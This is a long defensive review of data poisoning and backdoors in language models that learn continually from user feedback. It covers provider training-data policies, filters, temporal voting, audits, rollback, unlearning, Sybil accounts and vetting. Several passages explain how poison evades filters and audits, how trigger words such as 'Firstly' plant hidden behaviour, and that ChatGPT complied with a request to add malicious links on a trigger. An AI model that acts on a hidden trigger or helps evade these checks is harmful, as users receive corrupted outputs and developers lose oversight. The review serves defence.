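| Company | May it train on individuals' data? | May it train on organisations' data? |
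|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Not by default |
| Cursor | Yes, if the user's Privacy Mode is off | Not by default for teams, which start with Privacy Mode on |

OpenAI applies the same default to free and paid individual plans. *What if I want to keep my history on* lists Free, Plus and Pro accounts together. Anthropic used to require individuals to opt in, but it changed its terms in August 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the new policy as opt-out.

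Ratings are an exception to these rules. If someone who has opted out of training rates a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also use a conversation that a business user has rated, although administrators of team and enterprise accounts can switch the rating button off. An employee of a business customer, or someone using the employee's account, could therefore still supply training data by rating a reply.

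Letting people opt out can slightly increase an attacker's share of the data, because attackers will leave sharing on. If 1% of users are hostile and 30% of the others opt out, the hostile users make up about 1.4% of those who remain. One poisoned conversation might also reach several models, because Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years when users allow training. If a user later opts out, Anthropic stops using their old chats in future training, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out does not remove them from models already trained.

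Anthropic can train its safeguards on conversations that its software flags as possibly unsafe, even when the user has opted out. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison safety classifiers that developers retrain on attacks seen in use.

Privacy rules may also make poisoning harder to detect. Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat, and says it does not combine a user's feedback with that person's other conversations. The filters that Ju and colleagues tested on BlenderBot 3 needed that combination because they used the rest of the sender's record to help assess each message. A company with such a policy would have to assess the account before removing the link, or judge each rated conversation without knowing what else the same person had sent.

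## Checks for data from any source: delay, testing and rollback

A company can choose when to train on a conversation, test the updated model and undo a bad update without knowing who sent the conversation. These checks therefore apply even when an attacker's accounts all look honest.

### Holding new data back

A holding period is a delay between receiving data and training on it. During the delay, users may report abuse, software may close fake accounts, and the operator can compare one day's data with the next.

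*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can get a malicious edit to Wikipedia into training data even if editors soon remove it. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which it takes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a particular article and edit the article just beforehand. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot. One remedy is to hold the snapshot back until editors have reviewed the latest changes, though this would not stop subtle edits that an attacker makes slowly from many accounts.

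No volunteer editors check private conversations, so delaying their use in training helps mainly by slowing down a dynamic attacker. A five-hour cycle gives the attacker up to about 1,750 rounds of trial and adjustment a year. If the service holds data for a week before training on it, the attacker gets about 52 rounds, though they can try several ideas in each.

Delay also makes the training data older. At Cursor's pace, data held for a day would come from a model about five versions old, but Cursor tries to train each model on its own recent output. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured how quickly data can age by training classifiers to sort HuffPost headlines by category. On world news, a classifier trained on the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest twelve months. On travel, the classifier trained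 on twelve months did better (62.3% against 52.3%). HuffPost used most of its categories for only some of the months, which may exaggerate the ageing, but an operator could reasonably hold data longer on subjects that change slowly.

### Screening what arrives

The operator can screen the data during the delay. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested a rule that needs less computation than the impact test for spam messages and, unlike user trust scores, doesn't depend on who sent the data. The current model estimates the probability of the label attached to each new example, and the operator drops the example if that probability is below 10%. In one experiment, poisoning 10% of the data raised a classifier's rate of confusing the handwritten digits 6 and 9 from 12% to 25%, and the rule prevented the entire increase.

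But the rule drops any example that the current model rates as very unlikely, including honest corrections of the model's mistakes. It also accepts examples rated as only slightly unlikely, so an attacker might still change the model gradually.

Even a very accurate filter can let through enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, start from the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 such documents can be enough. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to send about 25,000 for 250 to get past it. At 99.9%, the attacker has to send about 250,000, which is still a tiny share of a large model's training text. This assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of passing, but an attacker who finds a kind that always passes needs to send only 250.

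In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data that survived all 11 filtering and rewriting defences they tried, including some that assumed full knowledge of the attack. However, most of their data sets were entirely poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a filter's workings secret, so that attackers cannot practise against it, and regularly testing it on known poisoned data.

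### Limiting an attack by its dates

Where one person can open many accounts, an operator can't assume that the number of poisoned examples will stay small. Wang and Feizi therefore put the limit on time. They give every training example a date and describe an attack by two quantities:

earliness = (date when data collection ends) − (date of the first poisoned example) + 1

duration = (date of the last poisoned example) − (date of the first) + 1

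If an attacker sends poison in March and April and collection ends in December, the duration is two months and the earliness is ten.

One defence trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose there are 24 models and, without an attack, 14 would classify a headline as politics, 9 as business and 1 as travel. An attack that lasts two months can affect only two of them. At worst, it switches both from politics to business, and politics still wins by 12 votes to 11. Each switched vote reduces the lead by two, so two models cannot overturn a lead of five, however many poisoned examples the attacker sends in those months.

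The same reasoning covers models trained on longer periods. If each model learns from n months of data, an attack lasting d months can affect up to d + n − 1 models, and the lead is safe if it is greater than

2(d + n − 1)

With three months of data per model, a two-month attack can affect four models, so the lead has to be at least nine. The operator has to count every calendar month that an attack touches, so 60 days of poisoning that start in mid-January count as three months because they run into March.

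Earliness matters when an attack is still going on. An attack that began two months ago can have affected only the two newest models, while one that began more than two years ago may have affected all 24. In both cases the operator can calculate the guarantee from the votes alone, without knowing whether an attack took place. If the data may already be poisoned, the operator can use the lead to work out how long a past attack would have to have lasted to change the answer.

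All this assumes that attackers cannot backdate their data, though they may choose when to send it and may even block an honest contribution and resubmit it later. The assumption is reasonable for user feedback because the service can date each record on arrival. The certificate does not protect against an attacker who sends a little poisoned data every month for two years.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 91,329 headlines. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the correct answers were provably safe from attacks that lasted up to six to nine months, or that began up to eight to eleven months earlier. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.1% of the headlines correctly, and the researchers call the loss of accuracy from adding more voting models mild. The loss is presumably greater on subjects like world news, where the older models have learned categories that have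 since changed.

A chatbot would be harder to protect this way because two models seldom write the same paragraph, which makes voting on their answers harder than voting on a category. Running 24 large models also costs far more than running one. The researchers kept the cost down by using one pretrained network for all the models and training only a small classifier on top for each month, so the guarantee requires that network to be clean. In continual learning, if each checkpoint starts from the one before, poison from a single month can affect every later checkpoint, and voting no longer limits the damage. To preserve the guarantee, each voting model would have to start from the same clean base.

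### A fast learner and a slow one

Collinge and colleagues used two models that differ in speed instead of date. Both learn from the same data, but one has a learning rate of 0.1 and the other of 0.0001, and the system combines their outputs:

output = λ × (fast model) + (1 − λ) × (slow model)

The weight λ shifts towards whichever model has the lower error on 200 clean held-out examples. This is normally the fast model, because it follows real changes. Under attack, the fast model deteriorates first, so λ shifts towards the slow model.

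The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with 17% of the data poisoned. The weight on the fast model fell from 0.92 to 0.08 after the attack began, and returned to 0.92 once clean data had repaired that model. The combination therefore delayed the attack's effect and recovered sooner than a slow model alone could have.

However, a lower learning rate delays the harm from a lasting attack without reducing it. The method also depends on those 200 examples. If the operator used recent user data instead, which the researchers mention as an option, the poison would affect the test as well as the models. A planted error that none of the 200 examples reveals would not change λ.

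### Comparing the candidate with the released checkpoint

After training, the operator can compare the candidate checkpoint with the version already in use. Cursor does this with a set of standard tests. Pawlak and colleagues found that testing on the new batch can miss damage caused by that batch, so the test data must come from somewhere else.

General benchmarks can easily miss a narrow error. Suppose an attacker has changed the model's answers on a subject that comes up in one request out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including the subject, and one wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. A secret trigger phrase would almost never appear in the test by chance. An operator can learn more by giving the old and new checkpoints the same requests and reading the answers that changed most, but this also misses changes in answers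 to requests outside the test.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested a more thorough comparison, in which an AI agent inspected the training data and the model from before training, then used its findings to choose questions for the trained model. The agent caught about 50% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless training jobs. For a service that updates every five hours, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 18 needless investigations a year, which seems bearable, but the misses are more serious. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes three has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent was also inspecting data sets that customers submit to a fine-tuning service, where one person may have supplied all the data. It would probably do worse when a few poisoned conversations are mixed with millions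 of honest ones.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that questioning a model will ever reliably reveal a backdoor, and recommend also examining its weights at every checkpoint. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, suggests that today's audits could probably catch a model that always pursues a hidden goal, but that a goal activated only by a password would be very hard to find.

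### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the operator gives the candidate model to a small group of users and monitors it before releasing it to everyone. If 1% of users have it for a day and a visible fault appears, the operator can stop the release before the fault reaches the other 99%.

This works best for faults that are common and easy to measure. For instance, Cursor's questioning habit showed up as a fall in the share of responses with edits. An operator should also watch some measures that the training does not reward, to avoid being misled as OpenAI was by its trial of GPT-4o.

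A staged release can miss narrow errors as easily as a benchmark can. On a service with a million requests a day, a trial group of 1% makes 10,000 of them, so the subject from the previous example would come up about once a day. The user who asked might not notice the mistake. An attacker with many accounts may have some in the trial group and learn early whether the attack has worked.

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve each release, and an independent check that the weights being deployed are the ones that passed the tests. The operator should also log who approved the release and how it was tested. They concede that many of their measures slow developers down. A company that releases several versions a day would presumably have to automate most approvals and have people review only the releases with unusual measurements.

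### Keeping records of the training data

If the operator discovers a planted behaviour months later, it has to find out which examples caused it and which versions of the model learned from them. Banerjee and Aarne propose recording the source and date of each example, every filter or change applied to it, and, for text written by a model, which model wrote it. Ideally, they would also have the developer save the weights and the batch of data at every training step, but they expect this to create major storage problems. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving only the released versions, one every five hours, would take about 3.5 petabytes a year. Saving just an adapter for each version would take far less space.

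Frequent updates also complicate a standard check for tampering. A developer can verify a finished model by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with a stored hash. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights that keep changing have no stable hash to compare against. This problem lasts for some months in ordinary training but never ends under continual learning, although the operator can still check each released checkpoint.

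Forethought divides research into three plans according to how well a company protects itself. Under Plan A, the company audits its models, stops anyone from swapping in different weights, and tracks all its training data in a record that nobody can secretly alter. Plan B lacks the tracking, and Plan C has only the audits. The author suspects that leading companies are now at Plan C and considers Plan B temporary at best. The note mainly covers attacks on much more capable future systems, but the tracking would also help against ordinary data poisoning.

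One of its proposals is that a company could refuse any data created midway through training unless it had tracked and vetted their origin, because an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to produce harmful data that look innocent. This is closely relevant to continual learning, since almost all the new data appear midway through training when a model learns from its users.

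Keeping detailed records reduces privacy. In federated learning, a server can repair a poisoned model using its stored history of every participant's updates, but *PDLRecover* (2025) objects that this exposes it all to whoever runs the server. A chatbot company that keeps conversations for later investigation has a similar problem. It could keep only dates, batch numbers and fingerprints of deleted text, but investigators could then do little more than identify the affected batches.

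### Restoring an earlier version

The most dependable repair is to restore the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeat the later training on clean data. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this method as the standard for judging others. It produces weights equivalent to those the model would have had without the attack. The amount of retraining grows with the length of the attack. If a model is updated every five hours and poison entered it 30 days ago, the developer has to repeat 144 updates.

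That equivalence does not hold when a model learns from its users, because the later data depend on the poisoned model. For those 30 days, users were responding to answers from the affected checkpoints. Reusing their conversations may bring back some of the attacker's influence, but leaving them out also discards what the model learned from honest users that month.

Rollback also requires a checkpoint that is known to be clean. For a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, the previous release was a natural choice. With a hidden backdoor, the operator may not know when the poisoning began. In the attack by Pang and colleagues, the last checkpoint with normal accuracy already contained the attacker's preparation. It is therefore safer to return to a checkpoint from before the first suspect record than to the last version that passed its tests, but this requires dated records. Rollback is easier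 if users' data have changed only an adapter, since deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Dividing the data before training can also limit how much retraining is needed. One method compared in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) splits the training set into ten parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the models whose part contained poison. If all the poison is in one part, this avoids nine-tenths of the retraining. But 20 poisoned examples scattered at random would fall in about nine of the ten parts. Dividing the data by date, as Wang and Feizi do, keeps the poisoned examples from a short attack in one or a few parts.

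### Removing poison from a trained model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove the effect of particular examples from the finished weights, an approach called machine unlearning. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model, which they had trained on film reviews. The test conditions favoured the defender and included a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. None of the eight methods consistently removed the effects of the poisoned examples as well as retraining from scratch.

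Unlearning can appear to succeed while traces of the poison remain. Poisoning 2.5% of the images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. But the same method usually failed against targeted attacks, although overall accuracy stayed high. A common test of unlearning, which looks for signs that the model trained on a given example, also made most methods look effective when traces of the poison remained.

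Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked only on simple linear models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect, so more training on clean data does not push the weights back. The second explanation would also explain why honest users' data do so little to weaken a backdoor.

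In practice a defender won't have a complete list of the poisoned examples. If 250 examples are enough to plant a backdoor and the attacker sent 2,000, deleting 80% of them leaves 400, and the model could learn the backdoor again even in a full retraining. Later tests of unlearning have had mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, and one method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Di, Douglas and colleagues showed in *Hidden Poison* that an attacker can plant poison that stays harmless until the developer honours a request to delete certain other examples. A model therefore needs testing after a deletion as much as after an update.

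Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and then continued its normal training, the backdoor faded only slowly. Luong and Chen found in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that training a common type of adapter on clean data is particularly ineffective, because the adapter's changes are weak compared with the weights that hold the backdoor.

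The most hopeful recent result is that removing one backdoor from a model can also suppress another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor had its own three-word trigger and made the model do something different, such as switch to French or write in capitals. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that trigger, which appeared in only about 200 of some 20,000 training examples. In one 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of clean training without any triggers had no such effect.

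A developer could therefore plant some backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown backdoor too, as Forethought had proposed five months earlier. But two of the eight backdoors, both of which made the model write a fixed sentence, mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight also had the same kind of trigger, and an attacker could use a different one.

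## How defences should differ between vetted users and open submission

Delay, testing and rollback work even if the developer doesn't know who sent the data. A developer that does know can also limit how much each person contributes, compare contributors, and delete everything a dishonest one sent. How much this helps depends on what an attacker has to do to become a contributor. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on federated learning, describes two methods, which are creating fake participants and taking over real ones. Creating fake participants is easy under open submission, whereas an attacker facing vetting mostly has to take over real ones.

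| Source | How an attacker gets in | What attack remains | Defences worth their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contracted experts | Get hired, bribe someone or steal a login | Writing a backdoor into the training answers, or tampering with stored data | Several people judging the same item, hidden check questions, signed records, a cap on each person's share |
| Identified business customers | Break into a customer's systems or use an employee's account | Poison that resembles the customer's usual data | Strong login checks, a cap per organisation, comparison with trusted data, a separate adapter for each customer |
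| Ordinary registered users | Open many accounts, or buy or steal old ones | Slow poisoning from accounts with good records | Accounts that cost something to keep, limits across linked accounts, trust scores |
| Anonymous submitters | Open the website | Any amount of poison, with no record to judge it by | Using the data to find faults, while trusted people supply the right answers |

Vetting matters most for people who write the answers that a model learns to imitate. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, attackers who could write such answers did far better than attackers who could only rate the model's answers. Contracted experts often write these answers, so a hostile expert can do more with each example than an ordinary user can. A developer can reduce the risk from unvetted users by accepting their ratings but not their corrected answers.

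A developer cannot limit how much of the training data each anonymous user supplies, but it can limit how much they supply in total. If that limit is 1%, even an attacker with a million browser sessions cannot supply more than 1% of the training set. This protects the model's general behaviour, but 1% of a million examples is still 10,000, which could be plenty for a backdoor. It is safer to use anonymous data only to find out where the model fails, as Meta did with the trolls' messages to BlenderBot 3.

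### Sybil accounts

A developer that sets limits per account assumes that different accounts belong to different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this assumption for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without central control. Such a system can protect itself against a hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one attacker runs all of them under different names, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

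One idea for limiting fake accounts is to make every newcomer solve a computational puzzle. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. Even that limit holds only if everyone solves the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of identities. People sign up for online services at different times, so a puzzle on the registration page slows an attacker down but doesn't cap the number of accounts they can create.

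Defences work better when each account continues to require resources after registration. In Douceur's example, the system gives each identity a large amount of data to store and repeatedly requests parts of it, so an attacker can't reuse the same disk space for another identity. A monthly subscription has a similar effect on an online service, because an attacker with a hundred accounts must pay a hundred fees every month.

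Invitations are a weak substitute for vetting. If a newcomer needs only q existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls q accounts can admit as many more as they like.

A company that runs a chatbot is a central authority, so Douceur's impossibility result does not apply to it. But the company has to check identities itself or rely on someone who does, such as a bank or a phone company. Douceur warned that this reliance can fail when the other party changes its methods. For example, one storage system told computers apart partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have removed much of the central control over those addresses. A service that accepts one account per phone number would have the same problem if numbers became almost free.

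### What a limit per account achieves

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an attacker needs 250 accepted examples, each account may add five examples per update, and review catches half of the poisoned ones. The number accepted is

accounts × limit per update × updates × (1 − share caught)

With 100 accounts, the attacker can send 500 examples in one update and get 250 accepted. With ten accounts, getting 250 accepted takes ten updates, or about two days on Cursor's five-hour cycle. If the attacker has instead compromised two members of a vetted pool under the same limit, it would take 50 updates, or about ten days. Vetting therefore makes this attack take five times as long as it does with ten accounts, which helps only if someone notices the attack in the meantime.

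How well the per-update limit works depends on the price of an account. At 10 cents each, 100 accounts cost only $10, so the limit is hardly an obstacle. At $25 each they cost $2,500, but a patient attacker can buy ten for $250 and use them over ten updates. A limit on each account's total contribution would prevent this reuse. If an account may contribute only five examples a year, the attacker needs 100 accounts to finish within a year, however often the model is updated. But the developer would then have to ignore most of what its most active honest users send.

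The service can also stop learning from an account as soon as review catches one bad example. If it checks examples one at a time and has a 50% chance of catching each bad one, an account gets an average of one bad example accepted before it is caught. The attacker then needs about 250 accounts, however long the attack lasts. But if review wrongly rejects 1% of honest examples, an honest user who contributes 100 has a 63% chance of being excluded. This may be tolerable, because the service can ignore a person's data without closing the account or telling them.

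An attacker who can only rate replies may need far more than 250 accepted examples. If they needed 2,500, the attack would take 1,000 accounts in one update. But an attacker who needs 250 and finds a kind of example that always passes review needs only 50 accounts. Limits per account therefore work best alongside a check that links accounts that share a payment card, device or wording.

### Judging a large untrusted set with a small trusted one

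Because vetting everyone is expensive, a developer can vet a few people and use their data to judge everyone else's. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyses what this can guarantee. It assumes that a share α of the data points comes from an honest source and that the rest can be anything, including points an attacker chose after seeing the honest ones.

If half the data is honest, the attacker can submit an exact imitation of it moved to a different place, and nobody can tell from the data alone which half is real. Charikar and colleagues showed that an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The attacker's points either resemble the honest ones and do little harm, or look different enough for the algorithm to separate them. The list stays short because a convincing false group has to be about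 as large as the honest one. If a quarter of the data is honest, for example, there is room for about three false groups.

The developer then uses verified data to choose from the list. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and in some problems a single point is enough. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. Unlike most other defences, it can work when honest data is a minority.

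For the task of estimating an average, suppose that honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. If there are enough points, the best answer on the list is within a constant multiple of

σ √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true average. This bound is about 3.3 times as large when 10% of the data is honest as when 50% is. It doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, which matters because machine-learning data often have thousands. When at least 51% of the data is honest, the algorithm can return a single answer.

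These guarantees cover problems with a convex error function, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the error functions of large neural networks are not convex. Even for a simple linear classifier, the general bound guarantees nothing better than the error from giving both classes equal odds every time. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms produced lists of rather inaccurate answers. Verified data cannot improve the result much if every answer on the list is poor.

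#### Weighting each source

Charikar and colleagues treat the untrusted data as one pool. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, keep each source's data separate and compare it with a small trusted set. Their measure of the difference, the discrepancy, is

dᵢ = the largest value, over all models h, of |error of h on source i − error of h on the trusted set|

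If some model is wrong on 10% of the trusted examples and 60% of a source's examples, that source has a discrepancy of at least 0.5. A source that resembles the trusted set has a low discrepancy because each model has about the same error rate on both.

The method then gives each source a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, by minimising

Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first part favours sources that agree with the trusted set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, so that the model doesn't depend on a few. With λ near zero, only the closest source counts, and with λ very large, every example counts equally. The developer chooses λ by testing on the trusted data.

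Konstantinov and Lampert proved that the trained model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most 2Σwᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of source i and dᵢ is its discrepancy, plus terms that reflect the limited amount of data. A source with a discrepancy of 0.4 and a weight of 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.008 to the bound. The proof does not require most of the sources to be honest.

One test of the method used Amazon reviews of 957 products, which a linear classifier had to sort into positive and negative. For each product in turn, the classifier had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Its average error was 30.1% when it learned only from the trusted reviews, 31.2% when it learned equally from all the reviews, and 28.9% when it used the method's weights. The gain from weighting is small, but the results show that adding untrusted data can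 make a model less accurate and that weighting can reverse this. Nobody had tampered with these reviews, so the experiment tests how the method handles irrelevant data more than hostile data.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group, and damaged up to 59 of the others by blurring the pictures, shuffling the labels or making similar changes. They compared methods on 510 combinations of task and type of damage. With 50 groups damaged, the weighted method did significantly better than using only the trusted group in 442 combinations and better than weighting all groups equally in 468. With all 59 damaged, it matched using the trusted group alone every time, which is the best possible result when no other group is usable. Methods that take a median across groups failed once more than half of the groups were bad.

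A careful attacker would poison only a small part of a source. If 5% of a source's examples are poisoned, the error of any classifier on that source changes by at most five percentage points, so the discrepancy can rise by at most 0.05. With 100 examples per source, chance alone causes differences of that size. The method is therefore much better suited to finding suppliers of bad data than to finding a backdoor in otherwise good data. It also needs a fair amount of data from each source, so five ratings from one account would be almost useless.

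#### When most sources are honest

A developer without a trusted set can still have a guarantee against corrupt sources if they make up less than half of the total. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that the damage then shrinks towards zero as each source supplies more data, even if the attacker sees everyone's data before acting. The proof assumes that all the honest sources draw their data from the same distribution.

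The developer has to keep track of which source sent each example. If it merges everything into one pool and an attacker may alter a share α of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), or about 11% when α is 10%, however much data it has. A service that deletes user IDs before training, and keeps no other way to group the records by source, gives up the stronger guarantee that tracking sources makes possible.

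Recruiting more sources does not necessarily help. The part of the upper bound caused by the attack is proportional to the share of corrupt sources and to the uncertainty left by one source's data. That uncertainty typically falls with the square root of the number of examples, so 500 examples per source would reduce this part to a tenth of what it is with five. Opening a service to millions of people who each send very little is therefore a poor way to obtain this guarantee. Business customers are better suited because each sends a lot of data, but even honest customers' data differ. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result for honest sources with different kinds of input, in which a learner could protect a separate model for each source but not one model for all of them. This is a reason to give each business customer its own adapter, which also prevents one customer's poisoned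 data from affecting the others.

Some guarantees against data poisoning take the share of corrupt data or sources as given. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) attach a share of the training data to each prediction and prove that the prediction is correct unless the attacker has corrupted more than that share. The proof also assumes that the correct rule is among those the model could learn. The guarantee covers attackers who target one particular input, which many older guarantees do not. A developer who knows its contributors can reasonably estimate the share an attacker might control, but would have to guess if accounts were free and anonymous.

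### Where vetting fails

An identity check provides evidence about a person when they join, but their account may later be stolen. If, for illustration, each account in a vetted pool of 200 has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 87%. A developer with such a pool should plan for a few hostile members and limit what each member can do, as it would with the public.

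Vetting makes it harder to get in, but it can also give anyone who does get in a much larger share of the data, because the pool is smaller. If 20 contractors split the work of comparing a chatbot's replies equally, each supplies 5% of the comparisons, the share a paid rater needed to plant a backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The same contractor would be a tiny fraction of the contributors if anyone in the public could submit.

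Having several people judge the same item reduces each person's influence. If three contractors judge each pair of replies and the majority decides, a hostile one can change the result only when the other two disagree. This triples the cost of the labels, so a developer might reserve it for safety training and a random sample of the rest. Hidden check questions cost less. When collecting labels for their study of trolls, Ju and colleagues included a conversation with a known answer in each crowdworker's assignment and discarded all the labels of anyone who got it wrong. This catches careless workers well, but a saboteur can answer the ordinary questions correctly and lie only about the topic they want to influence.

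Forethought counts employees of AI companies among the possible attackers. Employees may be able to bypass the contributor system by editing the stored training data directly, without opening accounts or persuading raters. A log that nobody can alter secretly is worth keeping because it records changes made by the people with the most access.

Honest people can also pass on an attacker's text. A programmer might paste in code from a public project, or a company might add a supplier's documents to its training data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied this with ten simulated participants who jointly trained adapters for language models with 7 billion weights. All ten followed the rules, but their question-and-answer data contained planted examples. When 2% of each participant's data was poisoned,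 the trigger worked more than 70% of the time. From about 6%, it worked roughly 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

The trigger in some of these tests was the common word "Firstly", which honest users would also type. Zhao and colleagues showed that ChatGPT would comply if a user told it to add a malicious link to its answers whenever such a word appeared. A developer that trained on this conversation could teach a later model to do the same. Checking contributors' identities does not stop poisoned data that honest people submit, so the developer has to check the content. It could look for the same unusual passage in submissions from unconnected contributors.

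Relying on a narrow pool of users has drawbacks even if everyone in it is honest. Ju and colleagues note that crowdworkers are expensive and may be few, while feedback from the public is closer to what the public wants. Jin and colleagues also found that data from more users produced a better model. A medical chatbot that learned only from doctors might become good at answering doctors but learn little about how patients describe their symptoms. A developer can reduce this problem by learning from the public which questions people ask and where the answers fail, while the vetted group judges what the answers should be.

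### Evidence that large groups of users are hard to poison

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that the danger from ordinary users is exaggerated for federated learning as companies use it, for example to predict the next word on Google's phone keyboard. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

They objected mainly to the number of attackers that other studies assume. Attacks in the literature often relied on controlling up to 25% of the devices, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. The researchers considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who can only change the data on a device, and 0.01% for one who can rewrite the updates the device sends. Later work still often uses much higher figures. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors, assumes that the attacker controls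 10% of participants.

Even 0.1% of a billion phones is a million phones, which would cost about $25 million to buy at the researchers' price of about $25 each. An attacker could take over other people's phones instead, but would have to avoid detection and keep the malicious software working as the keyboard app changed. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

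When 0.1% of devices sent poisoned data and there was no defence, a photograph classifier's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%, and the accuracy of a model of shopping behaviour fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for recognising handwritten characters, with a loss of 2 points in one place and about 5 in another. Rewriting the updates did more harm, lowering the shopping model's accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% with only 0.01% of devices.

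Simple defences removed most of this damage. Norm bounding, for example, shrinks any device's update that exceeds a set size, so no single device can change the model much. With this or a more elaborate defence, attacks from 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests. Limiting the amount of data each device could use also worked very well against poisoned data. These results support limiting each contributor's influence before paying for complicated detection software.

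Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered groups of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that train a model together. In the researchers' tests, poisoned data from a small share of the organisations' customers had no effect. The researchers thought an attack on the training software itself was unlikely, because the organisations are bound by contract and maintain their systems professionally. This is a fair argument for trusting business customers more than strangers, but it rests on judgement rather than a count of real break-ins.

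### Does this apply to language models?

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, so their evidence applies best to those. A few hostile accounts would probably struggle to do this to a chatbot too. But the paper acknowledges that simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor in federated learning despite the best defences. The same mislabelling had no effect when the aim was to reduce general accuracy. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write one kind of insecure code is much closer to the backdoor case.

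The study also assumes that the service has already dealt with Sybil accounts. It suggests that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. This is sensible, but it means the results are not evidence that open submission is safe. A fake chatbot account may require only an email address, while a fake phone has to pass as a real device. If 100 million people contribute data to a service, 0.1% is 100,000 accounts, which is 1,000 times as many as the attacker in the illustration needed.

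Chatbot users can also watch the model change. In the systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the model being trained is different from the one that answers users, so someone who only uses the product can't see the effect of their data. Cursor's users can see that effect within hours, so they could act as dynamic attackers. The researchers ruled this out for anyone who only supplies data.

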